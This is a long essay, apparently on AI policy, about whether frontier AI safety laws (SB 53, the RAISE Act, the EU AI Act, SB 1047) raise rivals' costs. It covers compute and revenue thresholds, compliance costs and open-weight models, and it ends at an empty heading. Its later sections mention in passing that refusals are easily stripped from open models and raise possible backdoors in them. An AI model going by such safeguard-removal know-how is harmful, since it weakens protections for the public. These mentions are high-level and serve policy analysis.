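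Regulation may come too late in an emergency. In 2020 the U.S. government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the Covid-19 pandemic, with the attorney general's approval and officials at the meetings. A similar emergency arrangement for AI would let developers act together under government supervision.

### Cohere's cartel argument

Aidan Gomez thinks the antitrust request reveals the companies' real motive. In his essay for Cohere, he accuses a few dominant companies of using fear to "bend competition rules" and dictate terms to everyone else. A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit output or fix prices. That definition fits an agreement to hold back models quite well, but it doesn't fit an agreement on how to test them unless the companies use the test to keep others out.

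Cohere competes with the leading AI companies. It would benefit if they alone slowed down, because it could catch up. Firms outside a cartel often benefit from it. But Cohere would suffer if the leaders' standards applied to it too, which could happen without any law if its customers started to demand certification. Gomez therefore has a commercial reason to attack the shared standards.

His main historical comparison is with credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. In 1975, he writes, the SEC designated three of them for use in its capital rules and never published criteria for adding others. Borrowers paid for their own ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three agencies. They later gave top ratings to securities built from risky mortgages and "nearly took the global economy down".

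Gomez's account is mostly accurate. The SEC's 1975 rule let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, and its staff recognised Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch without defining what qualified them. Congress created a proper registration process only in 2006. But Gomez leaves out that the SEC recognised at least four other agencies in the 1980s and early 1990s, all of which had disappeared through mergers by about 2000. The agencies had also mostly begun charging issuers in the early 1970s, before the rule, so the SEC did not invent that practice.

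He is right about the ratings themselves. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The commission called the rating agencies key enablers of the crisis, though it also blamed lenders, banks and regulators.

The comparison with credit rating agencies is a useful warning about the accord's auditors. A bank selling mortgage securities could choose whichever agency gave the best rating, and a handful of banks provided much of the agencies' business. AI auditing could be even more concentrated, and an auditor with only six possible clients would be reluctant to upset Google.

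The rating agency case is weaker evidence of a cartel. The SEC's barrier protected existing rating agencies from new ones, rather than large banks from small ones, and the public suffered because the agencies were too lenient with everyone. That is closer to corrosive capture than to the entry barrier Gomez fears. Ratings also had legal force, which the accord's audits lack unless a legislature adds it.

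More auditors would not necessarily help either. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch gained market share, credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's became less informative. Competition can make auditors more lenient when the companies they judge choose among them.

Gomez's other example, the European Union's 1985 competition exemption for car manufacturers, is closer to what he fears. It let manufacturers control who sold and serviced their cars, and he says they won it by arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical. The exemption covered agreements between a manufacturer and its dealers, which competition law generally treats more leniently than agreements between rivals. Even so, the European Commission decided that the exemption had weakened competition, and substantially tightened its terms in 2002.

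## Compute and revenue thresholds and who pays for compliance

Safety rules cost money to follow, and whether they shut out the leading developers' rivals depends largely on who has to pay. California and New York put most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the cost falls mainly on the companies that critics accuse of wanting the rules. The EU's test has no revenue minimum, so it can also reach smaller firms.

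### Who the laws cover

| Rule | Compute trigger (FLOP) | Revenue trigger | Maximum penalty | Companies probably inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | $1 million per violation | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI |
| RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | Same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement | The same five |
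| AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ | None | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same five and Mistral AI |
| AI Act, firms that modify a model | More than a third of the original model's training compute | None | Same as for the presumption | Few, if any |

The last column is partly inference because developers rarely publish their training compute. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* says only that a few companies may meet the state thresholds. New York opened a registration portal in November, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that must use it. An official list should follow, since New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended RAISE Act, requires the new office to publish the names of large developers that file. xAI qualifies easily because its affiliates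 include the social network X.

A company that meets the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold still has some duties in both states, such as reporting serious incidents. But the civil penalties in both acts apply only to large developers, so a start-up that ignored these duties would break the law without risking a fine under it. Cohere, whose chief executive called the proposed standards body a cartel, reported annual recurring revenue of about $240 million for 2025, which is too low for either state to require it to write a framework.

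Illinois will use the same $500 million threshold from January 2027. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the state's law, SB 315, sets penalties of $1 million and $3 million and adds a yearly outside audit from 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini mentions another state law with exactly the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's. California's 2025 thresholds are becoming a national default without a vote in Congress.

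New York's 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act lowered the original maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million and replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* gives $100 million in training costs as an example of the earlier trigger. The leading developers benefited from the lower fines, but companies that spend heavily and sell little benefited more, because they no longer count as large developers. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion before it had a product, and a revenue test can't cover a company like that, however capable its models become.

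The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower than California's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so it falls between the two. The EU's maximum fine can also take a larger share of a small company's turnover, because it is 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum applies below a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15 percent of it, while Google could be fined at most 3 percent. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, which should prevent the worst cases.

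Companies that adapt somebody else's model mostly avoid the obligations of a model provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. If a company can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields.

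Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the rule is different for the original developer, whose further training never creates a new model, however much compute it uses. This is a limited privilege, because the original developer already owes the full duties for the model's whole life. Incumbents get a small advantage from the transition period. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Newcomers have no older models that qualify, but developers replace frontier models so quickly that the two years' grace is not worth much.

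### How a cost can raise profits

In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the strategy of raising rivals' costs. They pointed out that it can be profitable even if the rivals stay in business, and that it doesn't require a company to sell at a loss for years, as trying to ruin competitors with low prices does. In the 1960s, small American coal mine operators had accused large, mechanised ones of something similar. They alleged that the large operators had agreed with the miners' union to impose high wages on the whole industry, which hurt small mines more because they used more labour per ton.

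A simple model shows when the strategy works. Suppose that an incumbent and a rival sell the same product, and that the price is 100 minus their total output. Each unit costs the incumbent 40 to make and the rival 50. Each firm chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces:

incumbent's output = (60 − rival's output) / 2

rival's output = (50 − incumbent's output) / 2

Solving the two equations gives outputs of about 23.3 and 13.3 and a price of 63.3. The incumbent earns about 544 and the rival about 178. Now a safety law imposes a fixed compliance cost of 200.

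| | Price | Incumbent's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 63.3 | 544 | 178 |
| Both firms must pay 200 | 70 | 700 | Leaves the market |
| Only the incumbent must pay 200 | 63.3 | 344 | 178 |

If both firms must pay the compliance cost of 200, the rival would lose 22 by staying in the market, so it leaves. The incumbent then produces 30 units, sells them at 70 and earns 900, which leaves 700 after compliance. That is 156 more than it earned before the law. If the law exempts the rival, the incumbent's profit falls by 200.

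The strategy works only if the compliance cost is between about 178 and about 356. Below that range, the rival can afford to stay, and the incumbent has spent money for nothing. Above it, the incumbent pays more for its monopoly than the monopoly is worth. An incumbent that wanted to use safety law this way would have to judge the burden fairly well and would need lawmakers not to change it afterwards.

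Some costs grow with sales, such as monitoring customers' requests for signs of misuse. If both firms stay in the market, the incumbent's profit before any fixed costs is:

(100 − 2 × incumbent's unit cost + rival's unit cost)² / 9

Higher unit costs therefore help the incumbent only if the rival's unit cost rises more than twice as much as the incumbent's. If the incumbent's unit cost rises by 2 and the rival's by 5, the incumbent's profit goes from 544 to 560. If the rival's rises by only 3, the incumbent's profit falls to 529. A large developer may well monitor requests more cheaply than a small one, but it would need a big cost advantage to profit from a monitoring requirement.

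Customers pay a higher price when the rival exits. If both firms must pay for compliance, society is 244 worse off, counting customers' losses, both firms' profits and the cost of compliance, so the law is worth having only if it prevents more harm than that. Exempting the rival reduces the cost to 200 but leaves its product unchecked, which is a serious drawback if the product is dangerous.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act look much more like the exemption case than the exit case, at least for start-ups. In the model, the firm that still has to pay would oppose such a law, and much of the industry did. A California State Assembly analysis lists five groups as opposed to SB 53, or opposed unless it was amended: the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google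 and Meta. A wish to shut out small firms therefore doesn't explain Anthropic's support, though Anthropic might still hope to burden large rivals whose safety programmes are weaker.

The model leaves out competition among the remaining developers and the role of investors. Anthropic would have to share a departing rival's customers with OpenAI and Google, which also sell frontier models. Many developers already lose money and survive because investors expect profits later, so a compliance cost would drive them out only if it changed that expectation.

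### What compliance costs

The best-documented estimates of compliance costs concern a different part of the AI Act, its rules for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. In 2021 a team led by CEPS, which later helped run the drafting of the Code of Practice, priced the Commission's original proposal by breaking the legal duties into tasks, estimating the hours each would take and multiplying them by wages. For a system that cost €170,000 to develop, the duties came to about €29,000, or 17 percent of the development cost. A company without a quality management system would also need to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

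The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, applied the 17 percent to forecasts of AI investment and concluded that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers, who had produced the 17 percent estimate, correctly objected that it applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that were doing none of the required work already. The €31 billion figure extended an estimate for one kind of system to the whole industry.

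The same compliance cost is a heavier burden for a smaller company. A €330,000 quality management system equals 3.3 percent of annual turnover for a company with €10 million in sales, but less than 0.1 percent for one with €500 million. These figures don't establish what a safety framework costs a frontier developer.

A rough calculation shows the scale of training and compliance costs for a frontier developer. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. If the developer also employs fifty specialists to test models, write reports and maintain the framework, at $500,000 each a year including overheads, they cost $25 million a year. This staffing cost is an assumption and could easily be several times too high or too low.

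| Compared with | Amount | $25 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| One training run at the state threshold | $139 million | 18 percent |
| Revenue at the state threshold | $500 million | 5 percent |
| OpenAI's reported revenue in 2025 | About $13 billion | 0.2 percent |

A company just over the revenue threshold would feel the 5 percent but could almost certainly survive it. It could matter a lot to a company that rents enough chips for one large run and has few sales, but the revenue test exempts that company. The EU's rules offer less protection. A run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million on the same assumptions, less than the compliance team would. The Code's simpler procedures for smaller firms therefore matter more than they would under a law with a revenue test.

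Not all of the $25 million would be a cost of the law, because the leading developers already paid for testing and would probably continue if the statutes were repealed. The extra cost is highest for a company that had planned no safety work, and some of that company's advantage came from leaving other people to bear its risks.

New York also charges companies for its oversight office, a cost that MultiState notes was not in earlier versions of the bill or in the California law. The act requires companies to pay "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify in proportion to what. If the office cost $10 million a year and five companies split the bill equally, each would owe $2 million, which is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold and a negligible share of Google's. If they paid in proportion to revenue, Google would pay far more than OpenAI or Anthropic. The Department of Financial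 Services has to decide how to divide the bill, and few people outside the companies are likely to notice its decision.

### Costs that reach exempt companies

A company below the thresholds may still pay for the rules through its contracts. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says that the Illinois duties fall on very large developers but will reshape vendor contracts, procurement checks and incident planning. In New York, for example, critical safety incidents must be reported within 72 hours, and a customer's staff may be the first to notice one. A developer's contracts could therefore require customers to keep logs and report problems within a day. The customers would pay for that work, although the act doesn't mention them.

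Kierce, Gamino-Cheong and Hopkins-Gillispie predict in *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* that organisations using frontier models will have to document and escalate signs of risk quickly. The prediction is plausible, though all three are executives at Trustible, which sells AI governance software, and so have an interest in customers believing it.

Customers' purchasing requirements could also hurt smaller developers directly. A bank that gets a published framework and an audit report from OpenAI may start asking every AI supplier for the same documents. A small developer would then have to produce them or lose the sale, even if the statute's revenue threshold exempts it. This would raise rivals' costs much as Salop and Scheffman describe, even if no legislator or lobbyist planned it.

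A growing company comes under the law rather abruptly. SB 53 bases its threshold on revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a frontier developer that passes $500 million in December has the full duties in January. Illinois gives developers a little more time for its audits, which are required from January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

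If compliance costs $25 million, a company whose sales grow from $499 million to $501 million is worse off that year. Few fast-growing AI companies would turn away customers to avoid this. But the cost might slightly affect whether the founders sell to a larger developer that already complies, because it arrives just as the company becomes big enough to be a serious competitor.

As compute prices fall, more firms will cross the compute thresholds. If computing became 30 percent cheaper every year, a training run that costs $139 million today would cost about $33 million in four years. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations now and reports projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

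Those are counts of models, and one developer may train dozens. In the three states, most of the new developers would also stay below $500 million in revenue. The EU has no revenue threshold. Instead, the Commission can raise the compute threshold, and a provider whose model is above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. That argument requires lawyers and test results, which a small firm can less easily afford.

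### Regulating companies instead of models

In a joint paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that a compute threshold is the wrong kind of trigger for regulation. They would base coverage on characteristics of the company itself. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an example that lawmakers could change. Ball later joined the White House's science office.

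Their main complaint is that training compute no longer tracks ability very well. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Such models also do better with more time to think about a question, and a count of training operations doesn't include that time.

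The compute used to train a model is hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute that generated artificial training data, or the wasted part of a run that crashed and restarted. If a model kept learning after release, it would also be unclear when training ended. Two states might answer these questions differently, so the same model could fall under one state's law but not the other's. Developers would have a reason to stay just below the threshold, and officials would have to inspect training records to catch them, at some expense to both and with no gain in safety.

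A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would discourage developers from testing for them, though it sounds more sensible than one based on compute or revenue. A company that never tested whether its model could help build a weapon would not have to report that capability.

Some risks also aren't tied to a single model. A thief might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor for misuse. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers with banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in one part can spread. By contrast, regulators approve medicines one at a time, and what a manufacturer does after shipping a pill does not usually make it more dangerous.

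A $1 billion threshold should appeal to anyone worried about capture because it exempts start-ups and, the authors say, would reduce the pressure towards market concentration. It also makes the leading developers the main target of regulation.

Companies might try to avoid the threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that this would be easy to spot. SB 53 addresses the problem by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's.

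Efficient developers are harder for thresholds to catch. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of its parameters for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek then used V3 to build R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. The company estimated that V3's final training run cost under $6 million, excluding research, staff and failed experiments, so a spending threshold could also miss a developer like this.

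Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may cover too little if dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for such systems, and suggest investing in defences for critical infrastructure. They think the biggest developers would need special rules even then, because the newest risks would appear there first. That seems right, but an exemption for small firms still protects competition by giving up some safety, and it gives up more as training becomes more efficient. California's legislature conceded in its findings, which AGORA reproduces, that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be needed.

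LawAI, a legal research institute, told California's expert group that compute is an excellent first filter if lawmakers combine it with exemptions, tiered duties and a competent body to update it. The state laws follow part of this advice, using compute to identify frontier models and revenue to identify the companies that can afford to comply.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows more directly from banking. He proposes a special tier for AI developers whose failure would endanger the whole sector, with duties that depend on a developer's overall footprint and leave small and open-source projects free of heavy compliance. For the systems that developers use internally, he would also measure the possible damage from each model:

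compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the sector. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations that scores 0.5 on autonomy and 0.1 on reach would have 5 × 10²⁴ operations at risk. A model with half the training compute and scores of 1 on both would have ten times as much at risk. A completely isolated model would score zero, so Mehta sets a minimum for reach above a certain level of capability.

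The formula is closer to what matters than training compute alone. But someone has to choose the scores, mostly from information the developer supplies, and a developer can argue that its autonomy score should be 0.3 instead of 0.5 far more easily than it can dispute its revenue. SB 53's blunt thresholds are harder to manipulate once a legislature has set them.

### Who changes the numbers

The thresholds will need updating, and incumbents will take part. California's Department of Technology will review SB 53's definitions every year, taking comments from industry and others. The act directs it to prefer tests that are simple, that a company can apply before it starts training, and that outsiders can verify. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to vote on. New York's new office will suggest updates in a yearly report starting in 2028.

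Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a threshold applied to companies to need fewer updates than one applied to models, which would give lobbyists fewer chances to influence it. But if the threshold is a dollar amount, each company can see exactly what change would exempt it.

American banking law shows how size thresholds can change. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress applied stricter supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Medium-sized banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, lobbied against the threshold. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion but let regulators apply some of the rules to banks above $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion when it collapsed in 2023. The largest banks stayed under the strict rules throughout. Mehta gives a more recent example, the process for designating other financial institutions as systemically important, which regulators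 tightened in 2023 and proposed to loosen again in 2026.

If AI follows banking, the pressure to raise the threshold will come mainly from companies just above it, which would be corrosive capture. An incumbent that wanted to keep out competitors would try to lower it. A request from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI to lower the $500 million figure would therefore be much better evidence of an attempted entry barrier than their support for the present laws, although the request could also be honest if small developers' models had become dangerous.

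## Safety rules that assume the developer controls deployment, and open-weight models

Revenue thresholds spare small developers most of the cost of safety rules, but they don't help a large company that publishes its models' weights. Many common safeguards work only while the developer runs the model on its own servers. Slater (2026) argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that policy proposals too often assume one company builds a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. That describes Anthropic and OpenAI fairly well, but not a developer whose users download the model, so a rule based on that assumption could hurt open-weight rivals even if nobody meant it to.

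### What an open-weight developer can do

Company frameworks and safety laws rely on much the same safeguards, and publishing the weights ends or weakens all of them.

| Safeguard | Before release | After release | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | Yes, on the developer's own service | Never on downloaded copies | Monitoring by cloud companies that host the model |
| Customer checks | Yes, for early users | Only for the first download, since anyone can pass on a copy | Checks by hosts, and by sellers of dangerous materials such as synthetic DNA |
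| Staged access | Yes | Never | Nothing, so the developer has to use the time before release |
| Account bans | Yes | Never on downloaded copies | Bans by hosts, and lawsuits over breaches of the licence |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Only for incidents the developer hears about | Reports from hosts, users and researchers |
| Model withdrawal | Yes | Never | A safer new version, which users can ignore |
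| Protection of weights | Yes | Never | Tests that assume attackers have the weights |

Companies that host open-weight models can take over several of the developer's safety tasks. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few people can run it on their own equipment. Most users have to rent it from a host, which can monitor requests and close accounts much as OpenAI does. But hosts offer little protection against a hostile government or a well-funded criminal group, which can run the model on its own servers.

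Moonshot also showed that an open-weight developer can stage access, by offering K3 on its own service first and promising the weights by July 27, about eleven days later. It doesn't seem to have used the delay much for safety. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the company's technical write-up contained almost nothing about risks, and that users had found no safeguards against misuse in biology.

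### SB 1047's shutdown duty

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, caused the biggest argument about developer control. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which open-source developers feared meant a compulsory kill switch. A developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, so on a broad reading the requirement would have made open release of covered models illegal.

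Legislators narrowed the shutdown duty in stages. Senator Wiener said it applied only to models in the developer's possession and promised to make this clear, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. An amendment that Mowshowitz quotes in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* then tied shutdown to computers within someone's "custody, control, or possession". In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) told the open-source community to "rest easy" about kill switches. But the definition it summarised applied the developer-control limit only to derivatives, and still listed "a covered model" without saying whose. The text that both houses passed in August, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), fixed this by adding "controlled by a developer". A company that had published its weights could then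 have complied by switching off its own copies.

### Who answers for a modified model

The bill's treatment of derivative models was harder to fix. Derivatives included unmodified copies, some fine-tuned copies (those trained further on new data) and copies combined with other software. The bill forbade a developer to release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable mass casualties or similarly grave harm. The developer also had to describe how its tests covered later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

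The prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun opposed the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that opponents complained developers would fear liability for how customers used or modified their models. Wiener amended the bill in August in response. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, who then worked for one of the bill's sponsors, lists the main changes. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would not count as a developer and would have no duties. The original developer would have to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance". It would be responsible only for harm that its model had caused or materially enabled. Developers could also specify their tests before deployment, when they would know more about the model, rather than before training.

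Suppose Meta had published a covered model, and a criminal had spent $50,000 removing its safeguards and used it to help make a biological weapon. The criminal would not have been a "developer" under the bill. Meta could have been liable if the model had materially contributed to the attack and Meta had failed to take reasonable care, for example by never testing the model with its safeguards removed. If the model had only provided information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere, the bill would not have held Meta responsible for the attack.

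The final text's definition of a derivative covers a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, the criminal's $50,000 version would not be a derivative, although a court might still have traced the harm to Meta's original model. This exclusion was probably a drafting mistake, since removing safeguards usually costs far less than $10 million and the bill was plainly intended to make developers plan for it.

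The amendments did not satisfy Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he called the bill "a kind of purgatory for open models". That seems a fair description of the uncertainty. A developer could publish a dangerous model's weights only if it was confident about every modification strangers might make later, and no court had said how much confidence was enough. But the bill did not ban open release, and its compute threshold was higher than the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time.

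### What SB 53 and the AI Act require instead

SB 53 avoids the problem mainly by requiring less of all developers. A July 2025 draft would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model, but not to keep that ability, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted law has no shutdown requirement. It also doesn't make developers liable for harm their models cause, and Wiener designed it to spare start-ups and researchers who use or fine-tune other companies' models, as *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* explains.

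The law's wording also accounts better for open weights. A framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased" weights, so the duty ends when the developer publishes them. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so Meta would have to publish the same reports for an open model as OpenAI does for a closed one. An open-weight developer could state in its framework that it cannot monitor downloaded copies, and SB 53 would still allow the release. Because the law doesn't block releases, it is easy on open developers but also weak on dangerous models.

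The EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from writing the technical documentation that other providers keep for regulators and supply to companies building on their models. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, a provider has to publish the weights and basic information about the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it. Under the Commission's interpretation, a licence that forbids commercial use or restricts companies with very many users doesn't qualify, which rules out the Llama licences that require companies with over 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

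The exception does not cover models with systemic risk, so a company that publishes the weights of such a model has the same legal duties as a closed developer. The EU's Code of Practice adapts some of these duties for open models. Signatories have to secure a model's weights only until they publish them, and they can meet part of their duty to reduce risk by holding the weights back at first.

### Copied habits and irreversible releases

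Critics of these laws say that legislators copied the habits of closed developers and mistook them for safety itself. The early wording of SB 1047's shutdown duty supports this criticism. But legislators can make this mistake without help from an AI company. California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which had nothing to do with AI safety frameworks, required operating system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup. Apple and Microsoft could do that easily, but many volunteer-run versions of Linux have no central accounts. After open-source groups protested, Slater writes, legislators exempted software whose licence lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Legislators had apparently pictured the large companies they knew when they wrote the age rule, and they could easily have done the same with SB 1047.

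The other explanation for the burden is that publishing weights is riskier because nobody can undo it. Even the industry's 2026 statement in favour of open weights concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Khawam (2026) concludes from this, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, that governments can use export controls only at other points in the supply chain.

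Slater defends openness by citing an argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that safety depends on how people deploy a model as well as on the model itself. The argument also supports the case against openness because, if it is right, a developer that publishes the weights gives up most of its influence over safety.

A rule that developers must be able to shut down every copy of a model favours closed companies because it prescribes their way of deploying models. A rule against releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk leaves the method open, but it will still be harder for an open developer to meet if the model is dangerous. That disadvantage comes from the technology and would exist without any lobbying by closed developers.

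### How much risk an open release adds

The case for lenient treatment of open models usually rests on marginal risk, meaning the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with textbooks, search engines, closed models and older open ones:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it doesn't

Suppose a new hacking ability would cause $2 billion of damage a year once anyone could download it, and another company will publish an equally capable model in six months anyway. Publishing now would add only about $1 billion of damage in total. This is the right way to judge a single release, but it can badly mislead over a series. The second company can use the same argument about a third, and each release may look tolerable while the overall danger keeps growing.

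Keeping models closed seems to delay the spread of their capabilities only briefly. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate a year earlier was six to ten months. The delay still has some value, because four months is enough to repair a lot of vulnerable software. In biology, the length of the delay may matter less than whether anyone can prepare a defence at all. Amodei points out that capable models might soon help people make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case.

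An open-weight developer can partly measure how dangerous others could make its model before releasing it. OpenAI did this in August 2025, before it released its gpt-oss models. Its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. That version was less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model and only slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI wanted to release the models and evaluated the results itself, but other developers could run similar tests and let outsiders check them.

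Developers can also try to build safeguards that survive release. As Hedlin notes, users can often remove an open model's refusals easily because the underlying knowledge is still there. A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the AI Security Institute filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for several small models. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of further training, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Anthropic and the company AE Studio have studied a related approach, modular training.

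These methods will probably help more with biology than with hacking. A developer can leave out knowledge of how to make viruses more dangerous because most customers don't need it, but finding security flaws takes much the same skill as ordinary programming, which many customers are paying for. For now, open-weight developers have no complete substitute for withdrawing a model. The best partial substitute is to test thoroughly before release and sometimes decide not to release the model.

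### The dispute between David Sacks and Dean Ball

With Kimi K3, the argument shifted from risk to motives. On July 17, 2026, Ball, who had by then left the White House and become head of strategic futures at OpenAI, posted six observations about the model on X. He thought K3 was very good and only slightly dangerous. But he argued that open-weight models discourage investment in better models and, as Scientific American reported, that a world dominated by them could end in "full AI communism".

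Ball's fifth observation, which caused the most trouble, was a guess that the Trump administration would realise that its best strategy was to "create large amounts of regulatory risk around the use of open-weight Chinese models". This wouldn't require a ban. Agencies could issue soft law (non-binding guidance), such as a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors. The warning "needn't be that well justified", and it would still deter regulated businesses from using the models.

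Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture the year before, accused Ball of describing a strategy against Chinese open models. According to Mowshowitz, talk of a plan to lock in a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic also came from Sacks's reading of the post. Sacks used K3 to support his own argument, presenting it as what happens while America builds approval gates that China will ignore, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

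Ball replied that soft law of this kind already existed. Under the current administration, he said, several federal departments, NASA and Congress had blocked their staff from using Chinese AI, citing what he called "ill-justified claims of danger", and this had already sent a message to regulated firms. In a later post he wrote that his aim had always been to "describe reality as I see it". He stood by his earlier writing in favour of open models, though he thought they were approaching the point where the security risks would be too severe.

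Ball's wording mostly supports reading the passage as a prediction. He wrote "I would guess" and "I'd assume they will do some version of this", and he called the warnings poorly justified, which suggests he wasn't promoting them. Still, he called the approach the administration's "best strategy" and wrote of "a happy middle ground", so a reader could take the passage as advice. Even Mowshowitz, who defends him and calls Sacks's reading disingenuous, thinks the post included a subtle hint about how to carry out the approach. The prediction also held up well. Within days Axios reported that the administration might ban advanced Chinese models, and one of its sources described a push to publicise possible backdoors instead.

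Soft law would be an unusually convenient barrier to entry because an agency can issue a vague warning without a vote or a public draft, and a bank's lawyers may treat it as a prohibition. Outsiders would also find it hard to find out who had asked for the warning. There is no evidence that OpenAI asked for such a warning. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on July 23 that "having more models is a good thing" (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

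Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) makes a better criticism of the policy Ball predicted. According to the government, the Chinese conduct it objected to involved fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips, and a warning against open weights would address neither.

### The industry statement of July 2026

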